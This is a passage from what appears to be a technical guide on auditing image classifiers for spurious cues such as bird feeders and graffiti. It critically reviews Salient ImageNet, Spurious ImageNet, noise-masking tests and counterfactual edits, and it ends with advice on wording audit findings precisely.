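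Natural cues can also be easier to identify. They appear in ordinary photographs, so an annotator may see them among a unit's natural exemplars, while most of the contractors had only synthesized images. People can also guess many of them from experience. Li and colleagues found that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognize teachers, which an annotator might have suspected before seeing any evidence. The same expectation could lead the annotator to report that a model relies on classrooms when it ignores them.

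An auditor therefore can't apply the 49% to natural shortcuts. It came from people who had eight options and knew that one was right, so people naming the same cues freely would probably have been right less often. Success with a smiley face is also weak evidence that annotators would notice a slight blur. Casper and colleagues describe planted cues as "a basic sanity check", which seems fair.

Planted cues would be more informative if they resembled the shortcuts auditors worry about. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested automatic detection methods on natural artefacts in medical images, such as rulers and pacemakers, and on planted ones, such as timestamps and changes in brightness. Researchers could give annotators models with a similar mix of cues, along with clean models, and have them name cues freely. If annotators also stated how sure they were of each cue, the test would also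 measure their overconfidence.

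## An audit built on crowd workers' judgments: Salient ImageNet

Nobody planted the shortcuts in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so an auditor has no list of known shortcuts to check against and has to rely on people's judgments of the classifier's features. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi collected such judgments from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for 1,160 features, and the workers marked 160 of them as spurious. The experiments with people give some idea of how far to trust each step of this audit.

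### Choosing five features per class

The audit starts with a robust ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units. For each class $i$, Singla and Feizi took the training photographs that the model assigned to the class and calculated the average activation $\bar r_j(i)$ of each unit $j$. They then multiplied it by the unit's weight for the class:

$$I_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

Singla and Feizi kept the five units with the highest average contribution to the class score. An earlier method looked for units whose activation was related to the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected this approach because a classifier can get every photograph right by relying on a spurious cue, which leaves no mistakes to study.

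Ranking units by their average contribution can miss a cue that appears in only some photographs. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the class score in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the rest, while another adds 2 in all of them. The first unit averages 1.5 and ranks lower, although it matters far more where its cue is present. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%, but none of the five units chosen for this class revealed the feeder. The five units can also duplicate one another. For the class "badger", three of them had the same five strongest photographs.

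To save money, Singla and Feizi covered only 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly those that an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 classified especially well or especially badly.

### What the workers judged

Five workers judged each feature. Of the photographs the model had assigned to the class, they saw the five that most activated the unit, with a heatmap for each. Amplified versions of the same photographs appeared below, which Singla and Feizi made by taking 25 gradient steps to raise the unit's activation. A second panel described the class with a definition, links to Wikipedia and three more photographs.

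The workers judged whether the red area of the heatmaps focused on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious. Workers earned $0.10 per answer, or about $8 an hour, so they spent roughly 45 seconds on each feature.

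Workers' answers depended on how "spurious" was defined. In a trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called limbs spurious for dogs, since a dog is still recognizable without them. The main study instead defined a spurious attribute as one that is not part of the object. Its labels therefore record whether an attribute belongs to the object, but not whether a classifier needs it.

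Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, used the same procedure for the remaining 768 classes.

| | Features judged | Marked spurious | Classes with a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 232 classes | 1,160 | 160 (13.8%) | 93 (40%) |
| 768 classes added later | 3,840 | 468 (12.2%) | 264 (34%) |
| All 1,000 classes | 5,000 | 630 (12.6%) | 357 (36%) |

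The rates are similar, so the original study's unusual choice of classes did not distort its results much. For 15 classes, including "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers marked all five features as spurious.

Even the full list is incomplete. Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test from harmful cues for 100 classes, and Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of them. One of the 46 is "freight car", even though the instructions to workers had mentioned graffiti on a freight car as an example of a separate object. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 cues from those their own method had found, so this result does not give a miss rate for spurious cues in general.

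### How far the workers' judgments can go wrong

The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is no direct objection to the audit, because its workers saw photographs too.

The workers were also asked only where the red area lay, which is easier than naming a feature, so many wrong names, such as "fence" for wires, need not affect the audit. But the location doesn't always show what a feature responds to. If a unit responded to evening light falling on an animal, the heatmap would mark the animal, and workers would call the feature part of the main object.

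People may also be too quick to assume that a unit responds to the main object, which was usually a good guess in the experiment with covered photographs. In the audit, a worker who always answered "main object" without looking at the pictures would have agreed with the majority on 86% of the features but missed every spurious one.

The choice of photographs made spurious features harder to spot. The model had assigned all five to the same class, so nearly all of them would show the object as well as any cue that accompanied it. Workers saw no photographs of the class that activated the unit weakly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) later used such photographs to interpret features. For one unit that contributed to the class "waterbird", the photographs that activated it most showed birds against water and those that activated it least showed birds on land, which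 makes it much clearer that the unit responds to the background.

### The cougar and the wires

Singla and Feizi relied on synthetic images only when photographs and heatmaps were not enough. They told workers to ignore these amplified images unless the red area covered more than one object. One example in the instructions showed a cougar behind wires, where the amplified image was needed to single out the wires.

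The evidence that people can use synthetic images in this way is weak. In the experiment with covered photographs, synthetic images helped people only slightly. *Feature Accentuation* tested a more similar method that also starts from the photograph being explained, but the method's benefit over no explanation could easily have been due to chance.

Using a robust model may have helped, as one did in the nine-model comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, but none of these experiments tested amplified photographs from a robust model, so their results apply only indirectly. Measuring the unit's activation on cougars without wires and on wires without cougars would check the cougar example more directly.

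Neuhaus and colleagues raise a different concern. The amplification starts from a photograph that already contains the cue, so it can only show the cue becoming stronger, not the model producing it from nothing. This matters for judging how much a class depends on the cue, but less for choosing between cougar and wires, since both are in the photograph from the start.

It is unclear how many labels depended on the amplified images. Workers used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times in their written reasons, and "amplified" only 29 times. Singla and Feizi infer that workers relied mostly on the heatmaps. The counts probably exaggerate the difference, because the question contained the word "highlighted". But if workers did largely ignore the amplified images, they may have settled some of the ambiguous cases using a heatmap that covered both candidates.

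### What a majority of five can correct

Taking the majority answer removes many individual mistakes. If each worker errs independently with probability $\eta$, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

$$10\eta^3(1-\eta)^2 + 5\eta^4(1-\eta) + \eta^5$$

At the 13% error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured, the majority would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. Because there were about six times as many core features as spurious ones, about 18 of the 160 features marked spurious, or roughly one in nine, would actually be core.

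The true number could be lower or higher, because the 13% comes from a different task. The workers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent when all five look at the same misleading heatmap, and voting cannot correct a mistake most of them share.

For the class "groom", Neuhaus and colleagues found that four of the five units had very similar photographs and heatmaps, but the workers marked three of these units as spurious and one as core. Three of the four decisions were by three votes to two. An auditor could treat labels with such narrow majorities as undecided and ask more people.

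The confidence ratings might have helped identify doubtful labels, but Singla and Feizi do not analyse them. Even if they had, the ratings could not have shown whether the workers were overconfident, because nobody knows which of their answers were right.

### What the 95% validation shows

After labelling the features, Singla and Feizi wanted to use the heatmaps to mark core and spurious regions in many more photographs. For each feature, they took the 65 photographs in the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. They needed to know whether the heatmaps still marked the same thing in the lowest-ranked of these photographs.

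For each of the 160 spurious features, Salient ImageNet showed workers the five photographs, out of 65, that activated the feature most and the five that activated it least, all with heatmaps. Workers could answer that the heatmaps in the two sets focused on the same thing or on different things, or that one of the sets was unclear. For 152 features (95%), the majority answered "same".

This supports using the heatmaps as rough masks for those 65 photographs, but it does not show that 95% of the labels are right. If the heatmaps cover both a cougar and wires in all ten photographs, "same" is the correct answer whichever of the two the unit responds to. The workers did not have to name the feature or decide again whether it was spurious. They also never compared heatmaps from two different units, so the study has no estimate of how often people wrongly answer "same".

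The result covers only a narrow part of the unit's activation range, and Zimmermann and colleagues found in their percentile experiment that people's understanding of a unit drops quickly outside such a range. When Singla and colleagues extended the dataset, they went further down the ranking, to the top 260 photographs, or 20% of each class. This time they also checked core features. Workers judged that the heatmaps kept marking the same thing for 95.3% of all features, but the rate was 96.5% for core features and only 86.8% for spurious ones.

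The lower figure is therefore the better one for an auditor who wants a list of shortcuts. The fall from 95% to 87% suggests that spurious features become less consistent further down the ranking, though the later study also included more features, and its workers answered more detailed questions.

### Adding noise to the marked regions

None of these judgments shows that a classifier relies on the marked cues, so Singla and Feizi also altered the photographs. They added random noise to a photograph $x$ with the formula

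$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by the heatmap's value there. They preferred noise to blacking out the region because classifiers have not been trained on photographs with black patches. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still see what the photograph shows.

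The most striking result was for the class "drake", which an ordinary ResNet-50 classified with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to the regions for either of the class's two spurious features, such as the water, reduced accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points, while adding it to the regions for the three core features, such as the bird's head, reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. Singla and Feizi concluded that the model relied heavily on spurious features for this class.

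Part of the difference arose because the heatmaps for spurious features often covered more of the picture, so the same $\sigma$ added more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test for core features with a higher $\sigma$, chosen to make the total noise roughly equal. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for one spurious and one core feature from each of six classes.

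| Class | Noise on spurious region | Noise on core region, same $\sigma$ | Noise on core region, similar total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar after this correction. They are similar for 11 of the 15 classes shown, including "drake", where the gap narrows but remains large. But the order reverses for "house finch", "coucal" and "jacamar", and the two regions are about equal for "bulbul". Each result is based on 65 photographs, so one photograph changes it by 1.5 points.

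The 15 classes were not typical either, because they came from 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core feature. Each class has five features, so there are often several pairs to compare, which makes a large gap easier to find.

### Why four models lost about as much from both kinds of noise

Singla and Feizi also averaged accuracy over classes for four ordinary classifiers: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise level, adding noise to core regions reduced accuracy about as much as adding it to spurious regions. They took this to mean that the models do not distinguish between the two kinds of region when classifying an object.

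The same result could have other causes. Noise alters a region without removing the cue, and a model might react to the noise itself. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, discuss this problem as "missingness bias", where a model responds to whatever replaces a missing part of the image. They avoid it by deleting patches from a vision transformer's input instead of covering them, which is not possible with the four classifiers in this test.

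Core features may also be redundant. A classifier that relies entirely on the bird could still recognize it by its body when noise covers its head. Wrong labels would also make the two averages more alike, because each group would contain some features that belong in the other.

Singla and colleagues later identified further problems with the test. The original study had measured the effects of the two kinds of noise on different sets of photographs. Its masks for core and spurious regions could also overlap, so noise meant for the background might have covered part of the object.

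A revised test used the same photographs for both conditions, with the core mask enlarged and everything outside it treated as non-core. All 42 models tested lost more accuracy from noise on the core region than from noise outside it. The table gives the accuracy of four of them. DeiT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other three resemble models from the original test.

| Model | No noise | Noise outside core region | Noise on core region | Relative core sensitivity |
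|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 81.4 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 0.33 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 0.22 |

The original finding that models treat the two regions alike therefore depended on how the test was set up. But the revised test may err in the other direction, because it enlarged the core mask by up to 30 pixels on each side in images that are typically 224 pixels across. Some cues right next to the object, such as a branch under a bird's feet, would then count as core.

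The last column is meant to correct for the fact that some models tolerate noise better than others. If $a_C$ is accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_S$ is accuracy with noise on it, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy. Vision transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41, which Singla and colleagues interpret as a sign that transformers rely more on spurious features. In the raw figures, however, DeiT-B/16 lost only about one point from noise outside the core region, while ResNet-50 lost nearly eight, so which of them seems more reliant on its surroundings depends largely on the measure.

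Singla and colleagues also found some evidence that did not involve noise. They compared photographs the robust ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to a class with those it classified correctly. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the class's spurious features more strongly and its core features less strongly. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so spurious features sometimes help the model classify correctly. A flame, for example, can help it recognize a matchstick that is mostly outside the picture.

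### Later uses of the labels

Researchers have since also used the labels to train models. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise outside the core regions and a penalty for sensitivity to changes there. Its accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52% to 64%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall. Because the model was trained on the same kind of noise, part of the gain may come from learning to ignore noise rather than from no longer using spurious cues.

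Wang and colleagues avoided altering photographs altogether. They used the 630 spurious features to rank the photographs in each class by how strongly the cues appeared to be present. For a photograph $x$ and the set $S$ of spurious features for its class, they calculated

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Photographs of otters in water scored high, for instance, and photographs of otters on land scored low.

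All 89 models tested were less accurate overall on the low-scoring photographs than on the high-scoring ones. This accuracy gap tended to be large for the same classes across models, which suggests that features found in one robust model are relevant to many others. In some classes, accuracy was higher on the low-scoring photographs, often because the high-scoring ones had the wrong label or showed several objects.

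These gaps are better evidence about ordinary use than the noise tests, but they can't show that the workers' labels were right. Suppose workers had marked a unit as spurious when it responded to the otter's fur. The low-scoring photographs would then be those in which the fur was hard to see, and models would do worse on them for that reason. Photographs that show the cue without the object would separate these explanations, and Neuhaus and colleagues collected such photographs for their own audit.

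## Testing a named cue with images that show only that cue: Spurious ImageNet

Singla and Feizi added noise to a cue, which left both the cue and the object in the photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues tested cues more directly by collecting photographs that show the cue without the object. If a classifier labels a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it, something other than the bird must have caused the label.

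### Finding candidate cues

Neuhaus and colleagues also started from the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet-50, but they examined directions across many units instead of single units. For each image $x$ and class $k$, they listed what each of the $D = 2{,}048$ units adds to the class score:

$$\psi_k(x) = \big(w_{k1}\varphi_1(x),\; \dots,\; w_{kD}\varphi_D(x)\big)$$

Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of this list over the training photographs of the class. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the lists differ most from one photograph to another, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. If $v_l$ is the $l$-th direction, with length 1, and $s_l$ is the sum of its entries, the component contributes

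$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l\,\langle v_l,\; \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\rangle$$

and the class score is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{D}\alpha_l(x) + c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the same for every image. The components measure departures from the average photograph, so a feeder that appears in a minority of hummingbird photographs can get a component of its own. The drawback is that a cue which contributed equally in every photograph of the class would disappear into $c_k$.

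The researchers made a synthetic image for each of the 128 components that varied most, starting from plain grey and taking 200 steps to raise $\alpha_l$ while staying within a fixed distance of the grey image. They kept the ten components whose synthetic images gave the classifier the highest confidence in the class. This favours cues strong enough to produce the class prediction by themselves.

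A machine learning researcher then labelled the ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, looking at the synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and a heatmap for each picture. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The labelling took about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. That is under five seconds per component, about a tenth of the time each Salient ImageNet worker spent on a feature.

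The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed only these and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The check could therefore catch false alarms but not missed cues. It also doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree.

### Photographs of the cue alone

To find photographs without the class object, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the component's contribution $\alpha_l$. They built Spurious ImageNet from the top of this ranking, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary models) assigned it to the class.

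The photographs include graffiti that classifiers label "freight car", eucalyptus leaves that they label "koala", and flags without poles that they label "flagpole". Some of these errors are less surprising than they look because an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes. If none of them is "bird feeder", any label for a picture of a feeder is wrong. Two photographs of bees on a feeder are more informative because "bee" is an ImageNet class, and all four classifiers still chose "hummingbird".

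A cue can also cause errors on objects from classes the classifier was trained on. Water jets appear in training photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

### Keeping the photographs that fooled the classifiers

Spurious ImageNet includes only images on which at least two of the four classifiers fail, so it can't be used to measure how often a cue causes failures. The failure rate averaged over the four classifiers is at least 50% by construction. Suppose a collection has 5,000 photographs of a cue without the object, and only 2% of them meet the requirement. Those 100 photographs are more than enough to fill a set of 75, and the finished set would look much like one for a cue that makes the classifiers fail on 90% of photographs.

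The choice of classes has the same problem. Neuhaus and colleagues could include a component only if they found 75 photographs that passed, so they had to leave out components with few failures.

The dataset proves that such photographs exist, which is useful to know in many audits. It cannot show how often a classifier fails on an ordinary picture of a feeder. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to collect the pictures without looking at any model's predictions.

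Neuhaus and colleagues did this on a small scale for three classes, collecting ten cue-only photographs for each without using predictions or component values. The robust ResNet-50 predicted "hummingbird" for six of the ten photographs of feeders, "gondola" for eight of the ten of buildings by a canal, and "flagpole" for seven of the ten of US flags. These high rates are the best evidence in the audit that the cues matter outside the filtered set. But with only ten photographs, a rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 83%. Neuhaus and colleagues also report these counts only for the robust model, which is much less accurate than the classifiers people use.

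*DASH* (2025) describes a partial remedy for the selection problem when testing models that answer questions about images. The method finds pictures in which the model reports an object but an object detector doesn't. It then retrieves similar pictures and checks whether the model makes the same mistake on them. The failure rate on all the retrieved pictures, including those the model got right, would be a fairer estimate, but only for pictures that resemble known failures.

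### Scores for other models

Neuhaus and colleagues scored each model by comparing cue-only photographs with ordinary test photographs of the class. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the class, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

for a randomly chosen photograph of each kind, ignoring ties. A model that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The table shows averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

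| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

No model's average score is close to 1, so cues found in one robust model evidently affect many others. The robust ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi used was not used to select the photographs, but it scores 0.651, nearly as low as the robust model that was.

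Training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably partly because that dataset has classes for some of the cues, such as "flag" and "bird feeder". But results for some classes are much worse than the average. For "flagpole", the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.279, meaning it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole.

The AUC is hard to interpret on its own because it is calculated from the model's probabilities, not its final answers. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill" and still classified over 70% of the cue-only photographs, which show handwriting, as quills. A model can also get a low AUC by giving low probabilities to real photographs of the class. This probably explains part of the robust model's poor score, since that model misclassifies over 40% of ImageNet's test photographs.

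For "puck", a model with an AUC of 0.69 classified every photograph that showed only the cue as a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck is often tiny or invisible in photographs of the class, and conclude that the model never learned the object.

### Whether the cue is the feeder

The label for the hummingbird component is "bird feeder". But when Neuhaus and colleagues ranked OpenImages by this component, many of the photographs that all four models classified as "hummingbird" showed red flowers. They point out that the synthetic image also has features of red flowers, that hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and that OpenImages contains few such feeders. They then searched Flickr for "hummingbird feeder" and filtered the results.

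The search added pictures that matched the name, so their presence in the dataset is not evidence that the name is correct. The classifiers' predictions show that something in the feeder photographs is enough to produce the label "hummingbird". It could be the whole feeder, its red colour, its flower-like parts or the combination of colour and shape. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are coarse. They could not tell whether a cue labelled as leaves or flowers was a particular kind of tree or flower.

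Testing the model on other pictures could show which of these names fits best. In the table, "yes" means the explanation at the top of the column predicts the answer "hummingbird".

| Picture without a hummingbird | Whole feeder | Red colour | Flower-like parts | Red and flower-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red feeder with flower-like parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same feeder recoloured grey | Yes | No | Yes | No |
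| The same feeder without the flower-like parts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Red flowers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White flowers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Red bucket | No | Yes | No | No |

A photograph of an ordinary red feeder doesn't help the auditor choose a name, because every explanation predicts the same answer. The red flowers are already evidence against "feeder" as a complete description, though feeders and flowers could be two separate cues. The auditor would also need a photograph of a feeder against an indoor wall and one of the same garden with the feeder removed, in case the blurred greenery behind it is enough on its own.

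Real classifiers won't follow the table so neatly, so comparing the "hummingbird" score before and after each edit, over many photographs, is better than counting changed answers. If recolouring the feeder halves the feeder's effect on the score, the accurate name is "feeders, especially red ones".

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested the component without naming it. They subtracted its positive contribution, and that of any other spurious component $l$ in the set $S_k$ for the class, from the score:

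$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(\alpha_l(x),\,0\big)$$

The number of unfiltered feeder photographs classified as "hummingbird" fell from six to three, and the number of flags classified as "flagpole" fell from seven to zero, so the components account for much of the effect. But in three of the feeder photographs, something else was still enough to produce the "hummingbird" classification. Even a perfect name for the component would therefore not fully explain why the model makes this mistake.

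### Guessing from a picture, then altering photographs

An older study used this kind of test to check a guess made from looking at visualizations. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) grouped similar Inception V1 activations from a million photographs and made a synthetic image for each group. They arranged these images on a map and estimated which classes each group supported.

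When researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed that one of the images supporting "shark" looked like a baseball. They guessed that the same detector responded to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They then pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

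They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The model's prediction changed to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size. A patch might work only by hiding part of the whale, so they also compared each one with a patch of random noise.

This is much stronger evidence than the synthetic image alone, because the prediction could have failed, but it doesn't establish that the stitching matters. Testing a plain white ball, or red stitching on a piece of cloth, would help separate the effect of the stitching from that of the round shape. Carter and colleagues also caution that many comparisons between classes yield no working patch and that they tested only one model. The two-in-five figure covers only these ten patches, so it is weak evidence of how often such guesses are right.

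Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to determine how to alter photographs to increase a component's contribution. In one example, it added graffiti, and the robust model's answer changed to "freight car". But the generator also followed the gradient of the model's confidence in the target class, which had twice as much weight as the component, so the edit was designed partly to change the answer.

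Such edits are better for suggesting a name than for testing one. In an example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an edit meant to change a classifier's answer made a watermark more opaque and left the object unchanged, which suggests that the classifier may use the watermark as a shortcut.

### Removing and replacing the cue

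A cue that is enough by itself to make a classifier predict an object may make no difference when the object is in view. For example, a classifier could label every feeder a hummingbird and still recognize every hummingbird without a feeder. Testing the cue's effect both with and without the object requires pictures with the object and the cue, with only one of them, and with neither. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes making the missing kinds of pictures by editing, for instance by painting a tennis racket out of a photograph and leaving its surroundings.

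Let $r_{oc}$ be the share of pictures for which a model reports the object, where $o$ and $c$ are 1 if the object and the cue are present and 0 if they are absent. The effect of the cue is

$$r_{01}-r_{00} \;\text{ without the object}, \qquad r_{11}-r_{10} \;\text{ with it}$$

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 suggested cues for each object, and an object detector ranked unedited photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from 2026, on the 100 Spurious ImageNet classes but with photographs from ImageNet itself.

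| The model reports the object when | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 97.0% | 83.3% |
| Object absent | 18.8% | 1.9% |

The bottom right figure is a baseline that the AUC comparison lacks. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the cue caused the false reports or the model reports the object in any picture. The differences are probably somewhat too large, because Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest gap for each class, out of up to 32 candidates. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as by showing the object from an odd angle.

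For LLaVA, one of the other models, the strongest cue for wrongly reporting a bird was "feeder". This fits the hummingbird finding, but the detector looked for whole feeders, so this result also doesn't show whether the model responded to the feeder itself or only to its colour or shape.

Editing one photograph in two ways avoids most differences between photographs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define a classifier's reliance on a cue $q$ as the drop in the score $z_c$ for its original answer $c$ when the cue disappears:

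$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same picture without the cue. The drop can be large even if the answer stays the same. They excluded pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. They also excluded pairs with a small drop, which suited their study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network. An auditor who wants to know how often a cue matters has to keep those pairs.

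Looking only for changed answers can miss a shortcut when several cues support the same answer. Suppose the object adds 3 to the score for the right class, two cues add 2 each, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Replacing one cue with its opposite gives $3 + 2 - 2 = 3$, so the answer stays right. Replacing both gives $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$, so the answer becomes wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained networks with eight planted cues and replaced the cues one at a time. Counting changed answers revealed none of the cues in three of five training runs, while measuring the change in score revealed all eight.

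Alavi also found that the edits need checking as much as the names do. In a test on standard benchmarks, language models proposed cues after comparing a classifier's mistakes with its confident successes, and an editor then added or removed each cue. Alavi first compared the effects of these edits with those of trivial changes, such as flipping or cropping the picture. By this standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, also counted as having real effects. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison, none did.

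Edits can also fail to remove the cue. When a generative model made the edits and another model approved them, only 14% to 43% of the approved edits changed the true type of background. So if an edit has no effect on the classifier, the cue may still be in the picture.

Replacing one property at a time can also correct a name. The AI agent built by Li and colleagues first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears better in "educational settings". It then generated pictures of teddy bears with and without such a setting and compared the model's scores. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its description to "child interaction". Every picture was meant to include a bear, so the test could not show whether a child alone would be enough for a high score. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) covers a similar range of alternatives by altering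 colour, lighting, objects and background as separate features.

### Wording a finding

"The classifier relies on bird feeders" could mean that a feeder alone is enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird", that a feeder raises the score when a hummingbird is present, or that the classifier fails to recognize hummingbirds without feeders. An auditor should write down which of these the test covered. The table gives wording for the hummingbird example. Neuhaus and colleagues did not run the tests in the last two rows on feeders, so the results in those rows are invented.

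| What the auditor did | What the report can state |
|---|---|
| Had people judge photographs and heatmaps | Two people judged that this component responds to something other than the hummingbird. |
| Collected cue-only photographs and kept the failures | Some photographs of feeders without hummingbirds make this classifier answer "hummingbird". |
| Collected cue-only photographs without looking at the answers | The classifier answered "hummingbird" for 6 of 10 such photographs. |
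| Removed the feeder from photographs of hummingbirds | Removing the feeder lowered the "hummingbird" score by 1.2 on average, and a placebo edit lowered it by 0.1. |
| Recoloured the feeder | The effect was about half as large for grey feeders as for red ones. |

The report should also name the classifier, explain where the photographs came from, and list the explanations that the test did not separate. A careful summary of the existing hummingbird evidence would be: "The robust ResNet-50 classified six of ten photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as 'hummingbird'. We collected these photographs without looking at its predictions. It also classified many photographs of red flowers as 'hummingbird', but these were chosen partly because classifiers failed on them. We have not tested whether the feeder's colour, its flower-like parts or its surroundings are responsible, or whether the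 classifier needs any of them to recognize a hummingbird."
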